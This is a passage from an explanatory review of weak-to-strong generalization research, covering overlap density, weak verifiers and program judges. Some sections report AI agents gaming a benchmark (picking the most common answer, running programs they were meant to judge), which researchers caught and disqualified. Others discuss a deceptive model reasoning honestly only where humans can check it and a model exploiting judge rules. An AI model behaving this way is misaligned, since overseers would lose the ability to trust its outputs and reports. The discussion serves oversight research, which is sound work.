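ε is the weak model's error rate on hard-only points, and D is how often the strong model disagrees with the weak model on those points. L is the share of correctly labeled overlap points excluded from the argument because the strong model either disagrees with the label or is not robust.

If the weak model is wrong on 40% of hard-only points and the strong model disagrees with it on 35%, then with c = 0.8 and L = 10%, the bound is 0.35 + 0.40 − 2(0.8)(0.40)(0.90) = 0.174, or 17.4%.

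With yes-or-no labels, each time the strong model disagrees with the weak one, it either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. Expansion guarantees that it corrects at least 0.8 × 0.90 = 72% of the weak model's mistakes, which is 28.8% of all hard-only points. Since the two models disagree on 35% of these points, at most 6.2% can be new mistakes, so the strong model's error is at most 40 − 28.8 + 6.2 = 17.4%. If c were 0.4, the guaranteed corrections would fall to 14.4% of hard-only points and the bound would rise to 46.2%, above the weak model's 40% error.

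So the bound depends almost entirely on c, which the theorem assumes. Overlap density does not appear in the bound. Expansion compares shares within each group, so a dataset with 50 overlap points could have the same c as one with 5,000. Density matters earlier, during training, because the strong model needs enough overlap points to learn the hard pattern, but the theorem takes an already trained model as given. The abstract's claim that the theoretical result shows the benefit is "a function of the overlap density" therefore goes further than the theorem does.

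*The Overlap Paradigm*, a LessWrong post with code for the paper's algorithms, claims more than the paper proves. It treats Theorem 4.1 as proof that overlap density limits a strong model's performance, and suggests using low-overlap data to limit a model's abilities. But the theorem sets an upper limit on the model's error, not on how well it can perform, and a model could learn the hard pattern from other data. The post reports no new experiments.

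Shin and colleagues did not measure c on any dataset, but Lang and colleagues estimated expansion for one task, between correctly and incorrectly labeled film reviews in general. Their weak labeler checked whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often in a review, and language models supplied paraphrases as neighbors. For negative reviews, c was 0.848 and training cut the error from 11% to 4%. For positive reviews, c was 0.497 and the error rose from 33% to 35%. These results fit the theory, though they come from only one task with two classes.

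Density does enter a later proof, in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025). The paper uses the same idea of easy-only, hard-only and overlap data to analyze a specific small neural network that learns from the labels of an even simpler one. When data is scarce, the strong network learns the hard pattern if n × p² exceeds a threshold, where n is the number of training points and p is the overlap density. Halving the density therefore requires four times as much data, whereas twice as much would be enough if only the number of overlap points mattered.

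Oh and colleagues also found that plentiful data creates a new problem. In a simulation with 20,000 training points, the strong network became almost perfectly accurate early on, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels. Without correct labels, it is hard to know when to stop training. OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty on their language tasks, where using correct labels to choose the best stopping point recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using weak labels.

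### Finding overlap points

Real data does not come sorted into these types, so Shin and colleagues wrote an algorithm to guess them. It ranks the points by how confident the weak model is in its label, then picks a cutoff using change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where the pattern in a sequence of numbers changes. It treats every point with confidence below the cutoff as hard-only.

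The weak model is confident about the remaining points, which could be easy-only or overlap. Overlap points contain a hard pattern, so they should look more like the hard-only points than easy-only points do. The algorithm scores each remaining point by its greatest similarity to any hard-only point, then uses change-point detection again to choose a second cutoff. Points above that cutoff count as overlap. In the film example, the ironic review that ends with "dull" should resemble the purely ironic reviews more than a review that just calls the film dull does.

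Theorem 4.2 gives an upper limit on the chance that an easy-only point scores at least as high as an overlap point, for idealized data where each type of point follows a bell-shaped distribution. The limit depends heavily on noise. With 40 features and a hard pattern whose average has a squared length of 40, it is about 3% when the noise in each feature has variance 1, and about 30% when the variance is 2. The analysis also assumes that the weak model is exactly 50% confident on every hard-only point, so the first cutoff causes no errors. Real models are sometimes confidently wrong, and the algorithm could then classify a mislabeled hard-only point as an overlap point.

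The researchers also used detection to decide where to get more data. In a later blog post, Shin (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, argued that efficient supervision will matter more as fewer experts are able to label difficult problems, such as advanced mathematics. If several sources of unlabeled data are available, the aim is to draw mostly from the one with the highest overlap density, without knowing beforehand which one that is. Their algorithm gives each source an upper confidence bound:

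score = estimated density + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often the algorithm has drawn from that source. In each round, it draws from the source with the highest score. The second term is large for sources it has rarely tried, so it does not give up on a source after one unlucky sample.

With two sources of density 0.9 and 0.1, 25 rounds and perfect detection, the scores after one draw from each source are 3.44 and 2.64. The algorithm then draws mostly from the first source, returning to the second only after a total of 3, 7 and 15 draws from the first. By the end it has drawn 21 times from the first source and 4 times from the second, for an average density of 0.77. Choosing at random would give about 0.5.

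Theorem 4.3 guarantees that the shortfall relative to always using the best source shrinks toward zero over many rounds, but it guarantees little for short runs. In this example, the proof's upper bound on the shortfall is about 1.0, which is uninformative because a density can never exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.13. The proof also assumes that every detected overlap point is real.

### Experiments on real data

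For the main experiment, Shin and colleagues used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak model and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the strong one. They used linear probing, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal activations. They tested this pair on 19 language datasets. On nine other datasets, from the weak supervision benchmark WRENCH, Snorkel's label model was the supervisor and a four-layer neural network was the strong model.

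They ran the detection algorithm on each dataset, then built training sets whose share of detected overlap points ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with that share. In the first of the paper's three regimes, with too few overlap points or very noisy detection, the strong model did worse than its supervisor. In the middle regime, it matched the supervisor or did slightly better, and in the high-overlap regime it approached the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels.

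All three regimes occurred with both language models and label models, so the method did not help on some datasets. The paper shows a graph for each dataset but gives no average gain across them. The definition of the low regime also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since one can blame any failure on noisy detection.

The mix of detected types varied widely. These are averages over 20 runs for three of the datasets, each with 5,000 pseudolabeled points:

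| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 744 | 407 | 3,850 |
| Anthropic preference data | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 |
| PAWS (do two similar sentences mean the same?) | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 |

The Anthropic data records which of two AI answers people preferred. Of the 19 datasets, it is the closest to the ChatGPT preference task, on which OpenAI had recovered only about 10% of the gap. The algorithm found 1,976 overlap points in it, but these may not be real, because the algorithm sorts every dataset into the three types whether or not it contains them. The counts can also vary widely between runs. For the IMDb film reviews in the label-model experiments, the algorithm found 4,485 overlap points on average, with a standard deviation of 2,621.

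More accurate labels are also a simpler possible explanation for the rising accuracy. The algorithm accepts a point as overlap only if the weak model is confident about it, and confident labels are usually more accurate. In the Anthropic data, 90% of the points outside the overlap group were low-confidence. Raising the overlap share from 0% to 100% therefore replaced mostly doubtful labels with confident ones, which could improve the strong model even if it learned no hard patterns. A better test would compare overlap points with easy-only points whose labels are equally accurate. The simulations did separate the two groups, and the overlap points were what helped. The researchers did not run this comparison on real data.

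They did test whether the detected points depend on the model used to find them, since the algorithm measures similarity between a neural network's internal activations. They detected overlap points with a four-layer network, then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the selected data. Accuracy again tended to rise with the overlap share. XGBoost showed the same pattern, though less clearly, when they detected points from the raw inputs without a neural network. This is good evidence that the selected points are useful to different kinds of model. It doesn't show why they are useful, because accurate labels would help XGBoost too.

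Further simulations tested the effect of errors in detecting overlap points. Mistaking hard-only points for overlap points did the most damage because it added nearly random labels to the training set. Mistaking easy-only points for overlap points did little harm until easy-only points made up at least 30% of the selected points. The strong model then relied too much on the easy pattern. A weak model that is confidently wrong is likely to cause the first kind of mistake.

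To test source selection, the researchers split each language dataset into two sources with detected densities of 0.9 and 0.1 and ran 25 rounds. On Amazon reviews and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, the strong model did better with the chosen data than with randomly drawn data, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers highlighted these two datasets and cautioned against always expecting such results. The test also favored the method, because the same detection algorithm created the two sources and chose between them. In practice, sources may differ much less in density, and they may differ in other ways that matter more.

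In all of these tasks, a model chooses among given labels. Writing a proof or a program is different, because a weak supervisor has to judge an answer it could not have produced. Shin and colleagues listed generative tasks, such as reasoning, as future work on their conference poster.

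## 2025 and 2026: weak verifiers and the supervision of stronger systems

Shin, Cooper and Sala are cautious in their 2024 paper about what their results mean for supervising advanced AI. They call current attempts to align systems far more capable than people "embryonic", and use small language models as stand-ins because such systems may be far off. Shin is bolder in a 2025 blog post, writing that weak-to-strong generalization "may hold the key to achieving superintelligence" and comparing it to academia, where people learn from imperfect past knowledge and then go beyond it. The only experiments behind this claim are those in the 2024 paper, in which fairly small models learned to classify data.

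In *Data at the AI Frontier*, a seminar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Sala describes "frontier data" as data near the limit of a model's ability, with information that weaker systems can partly use and stronger ones can use more fully. Overlap points are one example. He makes a broader case for data-centric AI in *Personalization, Data, and the Chaos of Fine-Tuning with Fred Sala* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to the hosts' summary, he thinks that people still undervalue data relative to architecture and computing power, and that weak supervision is still used in the data pipelines of language models, often under other names. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he is chief scientist at Snorkel AI, which sells data development to businesses. Neither the seminar abstract nor the podcast summary includes his position on AI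 regulation or catastrophic risk.

### When people are the weak supervisors

The overlap argument applies to human supervision only if people have tasks that contain the hard pattern but that they can judge in an easier way. Suppose a person cannot follow a model's long mathematical solutions but can check the final answers, for example by substituting them back into an equation. The final answer is the easy pattern, and the validity of the reasoning is the hard one. Solutions with a checkable answer are overlap points, while proofs of general statements are hard-only points because they have no final answer. Ideally, the model learns to recognize valid reasoning from the checkable solutions and can also recognize it in the proofs.

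But invalid reasoning can also lead to a right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are valid, and 40 of the 400 faulty ones reach the right answer by luck. A person who accepts every right answer mislabels those 40. A model that recognizes valid reasoning then agrees with 96% of the person's labels, while a model that only checks the final answer agrees with all of them. Training rewards agreement, so it slightly favors the second model, which is useless on proofs. If the 40 mistakes were random instead, no general rule would predict them, and checking only the final answer would have no such advantage.

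EleutherAI, a research group, raises the same concern about superhuman models. Burns and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model learns to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true.

Human errors on hard-only points may also be worse than the theory allows for. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, the weak network's labels on these points are no better than coin flips, so a strong model can memorize the errors but has no pattern to learn from them. People who cannot follow a proof, however, may consistently accept proofs written in a confident tone, and a model trained on their labels could learn to imitate that tone.

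A deceptive model is a harder problem. If it could tell which solutions people could check, it could reason honestly on those and dishonestly on the rest. It would behave exactly like an honest model on the checkable problems, so adding overlap points would not help distinguish them.

The best reply is that people need not rely on overlap points alone. A strong model may already recognize valid reasoning from its pretraining, so the labels would only have to show it that this is what people want. Experts can also spend a long time checking a small random sample of the proofs that ordinary supervisors cannot judge. If the model cannot predict which proofs they will check, it risks being caught whenever it cheats. Such checks work in mathematics, where experts or proof-checking software can often establish the truth with some effort. They help less with questions that nobody can settle in time,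 such as whether a long-term plan is wise.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why some correct labels may be unavoidable. In their example, every data point has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. A supervisor gives each point the numerical label 2u + z + v. The student cannot use v, so it learns 2u + z. Because the features are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients:

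| True value | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |

The supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, but the student does worse than its supervisor in the first and better in the second. No amount of unlabeled data can show which case applies. Adding more supervisors does not solve this, because comparing them reveals how their errors differ but not an error they all share.

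However, a few correct labels may be enough to choose how much to trust each supervisor. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much about them remains unknown, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Their results apply to students that learn linearly from their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

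### Other explanations for the student's advantage

A student can also surpass its teacher without overlap points. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways this can happen in simple models. In two, the student has better regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, so it avoids some of the teacher's errors. In the third, the student learns easy features from the teacher and uses its own pretraining for the hard ones, whereas in the overlap argument it learns the hard pattern from the weakly labeled data. Language models see huge amounts of text before any weak labels, so the pretraining explanation seems at least as plausible for them.

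*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75% because the two know different things. Suppose that on 100 questions, both are right on 45, only the teacher is right on 25, and only the student is right on 15. Together they can answer 85, which leaves room for the student to reach 75. The experiments covered 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite them as evidence that the gains depend on how well the teacher and student complement each other, as well as on accuracy.

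These explanations can all be true at once, but they suggest different ways to improve training, such as looking for better data (overlap density) or a different supervisor (complementary knowledge).

Oh and colleagues, whose theory supports the overlap argument, also tested the argument on pictures of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their normal brightness, then paired the pictures so that both digits were even or both were odd. The task was to classify each pair as even or odd. Pairs with one bright and one dim digit, about 48% of the total, served as overlap points. With 500 training pairs, the strong network scored 84.6%, below its teacher's 86.1%. With 1,000 pairs it led 88.3% to 85.9%, but with 2,500 its lead was only 0.7 points.

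This rise and fall fits their theory. They attribute the shrinking lead to the mislabeled pairs, which start to dominate training once the network has learned the dim digits and the correctly labeled pairs have little further effect. But the experiment did not test whether density matters, because the share of overlap points stayed the same throughout. The difference between the two networks' scores exceeded the strong network's typical run-to-run variation only with 1,000 pairs.

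### Tests with newer models

If people can only judge the easier cases, the model has to generalize from them to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that this generalization is limited and weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data distribution shifts, the strong model often performs worse than its weak supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) identifies confidently wrong labels as a particular danger in this situation. Such labels can also mislead Shin and colleagues' overlap detector.

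The result for reasoning, which Shin and colleagues had left for future work, is more encouraging. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that training on supervision from much weaker reasoners recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning, at a fraction of the cost.

The closest thing to a direct test of overlap density on newer models is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents' best method recovered 97%, and another,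 named "Overlap Density", recovered 75%.

Despite its name, the agents' "Overlap Density" method differs from Shin and colleagues' detector. It favors examples whose weak labels match those of nearby examples in the strong model's internal representation. It also favors examples that have many close neighbors and on which the teacher is moderately confident, then trains on the top-scoring half. Comparing labels with those of their neighbors is a good way to remove mistakes, but it does not search for a hard pattern. Another of the agents' methods trained first on the teacher's more confident labels and then on all of the data, and it recovered 68%. More accurate labels could therefore explain much of the success of "Overlap Density", as they could in the 2024 experiments. They are probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers' hand-tuned methods included training only on confident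 labels.

A third method resembles a label model. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies with clues such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees, then calculates the probability of each possible label. It recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, a gain that could have been due to chance. They suspect that their simple way of asking the model for its preferences produced too weak a signal.

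The small-model scores may also be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions to the server that scored them on the test data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on mathematics and coding tasks the agents had not used to develop it, the best method still recovered 94% and 47% of the gap, respectively. The second method the researchers tried on these tasks worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

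Some agents found ways to score well without using the weak teacher at all. On the mathematics task, one agent had the strong model always choose the most common answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted such tricks, but they detected and disqualified these entries. As in the example of the proofs, there was an easier way to score well than using the intended skill.

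### Choosing among answers with weak verifiers

A weak supervisor may be able to judge an answer that it could not have written. *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* (2025) uses this to reduce overfitting to the teacher's mistakes. In the paper's account, the overfitting happens because training on weak labels pulls the strong model toward the weak model's behavior. In its method, EVE, the strong model writes its own answers and the weak teacher only evaluates them. The training also keeps the strong model close to its original behavior. According to the abstract, EVE significantly outperformed existing methods and was more robust to unreliable feedback.

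Verifiers, which are models or programs that judge whether an answer is correct, can also help without further training of the strong model. A language model that often gets a question wrong may still produce a correct answer somewhere in 100 attempts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 with Sala as a co-author, presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers to look for that answer. Some are reward models, trained to score answers, and the others are language models prompted to act as judges.

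Weaver turns each score into a vote to accept or reject the answer and discards uninformative verifiers. A label model then estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct answers (a) and wrong ones (b). If verifiers i and j make their errors independently, then

share of answers that both accept = p × aᵢ × aⱼ + (1 − p) × bᵢ × bⱼ,

where p is the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates p from correct labels for 1% of the data, which can mean just five to ten question-answer pairs. It then looks for the values of a and b that best fit the votes of all the pairs of verifiers.

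Suppose 30% of answers are correct. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If only A accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct are (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.2) × (0.4/0.5)² = 1.23, or a 55% chance. If B and C accept an answer and A rejects it, the chance is only 7%. Weaver would choose the answer that only A accepts, even though the other gets more votes.

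In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers per question. Majority voting here means choosing the most common answer without using any verifiers:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average score of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
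| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and a perfect verifier. Its average was slightly higher than the 86.7% scored by o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. When the verifiers and the answer-writing model had at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver raised the average from 57.2% for majority voting to 70.0%, nearly matching majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter model.

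Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters on Weaver's estimated probabilities. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation spent on verification by up to 99.97%. Total computation fell by about 97%, because the large model still had to write the answers.

The label model's assumption of independent errors is doubtful for language models, which often share training data and biases. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. As with the copied source in the triplet method, verifiers that make the same mistakes can look more accurate than they are. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of olympiad problems where few of the generated answers were correct. Its largest verifiers were about the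 same size as the model that wrote the answers, so the main experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger system.

### Programs as judges

People cannot easily see why a language model prefers one answer to another. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write programs to judge answers instead of judging them itself. This extends the approach of *The ALCHEmist* from labeling data to comparing answers. The programs in their system, PAJAMA, score answers on structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. A label model combines the votes of 52 programs, and a small language model then trains on the resulting preferences.

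The programs cost about five cents in total, however many answers they judge. The table compares small models trained on preferences from language-model judges with those trained on preferences from the programs. The accuracy figures are for two categories of RewardBench, a test in which the model must pick the better of two answers:

| Training data | Cost with language-model judge | Chat Hard: judge / programs | Reasoning: judge / programs |
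|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | $183.67 | 38.4% / 40.6% | 82.3% / 59.5% |
| JudgeLM | $133.04 | 48.7% / 57.4% | 73.7% / 45.7% |
| PandaLM | $300.37 | 42.4% / 31.9% | 79.6% / 58.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the two improvements on Chat Hard, but random guessing would score 50%, and neither score in the Prometheus comparison beats that. The programs did much worse on reasoning in all three cases. They were cheap, but these results do not support the claim in the paper's subtitle that programs are "the future of evaluation".

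The case for these programs is stronger on bias. Huang and colleagues changed the order of answers or added distractions such as gendered language, rich formatting and unsupported references. PAJAMA's decisions stayed the same 64.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, a language-model judge. Answers with an added distraction won 20.3% of the time with PAJAMA and 44.0% with Qwen2.5-14B. Most of that difference came from references, for which the programs gave no extra credit. PAJAMA did worse on gendered language, where the altered answers won 15.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Another judge, Qwen3-8B, averaged 26.8% across the distractions, so PAJAMA's advantage over the best alternative was much smaller.

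People can read and correct the programs, which is useful for oversight, but some of the rules are easy to exploit. The structure programs reward headings and words such as "therefore", and a capable model trained to score well on them could add both without improving its reasoning.

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, used Weaver to combine the outputs of programs that check room plans and posters. For a music room, a program might check whether the chairs face the right way. The programs, written by GPT-5.4, had F1 scores up to seven times those of language models judging the layouts directly. The method failed with only Weaver's own filter for bad verifiers, so the researchers also screened the programs against about ten layouts that a person had labeled. After that, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote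 of the programs or the single best program.
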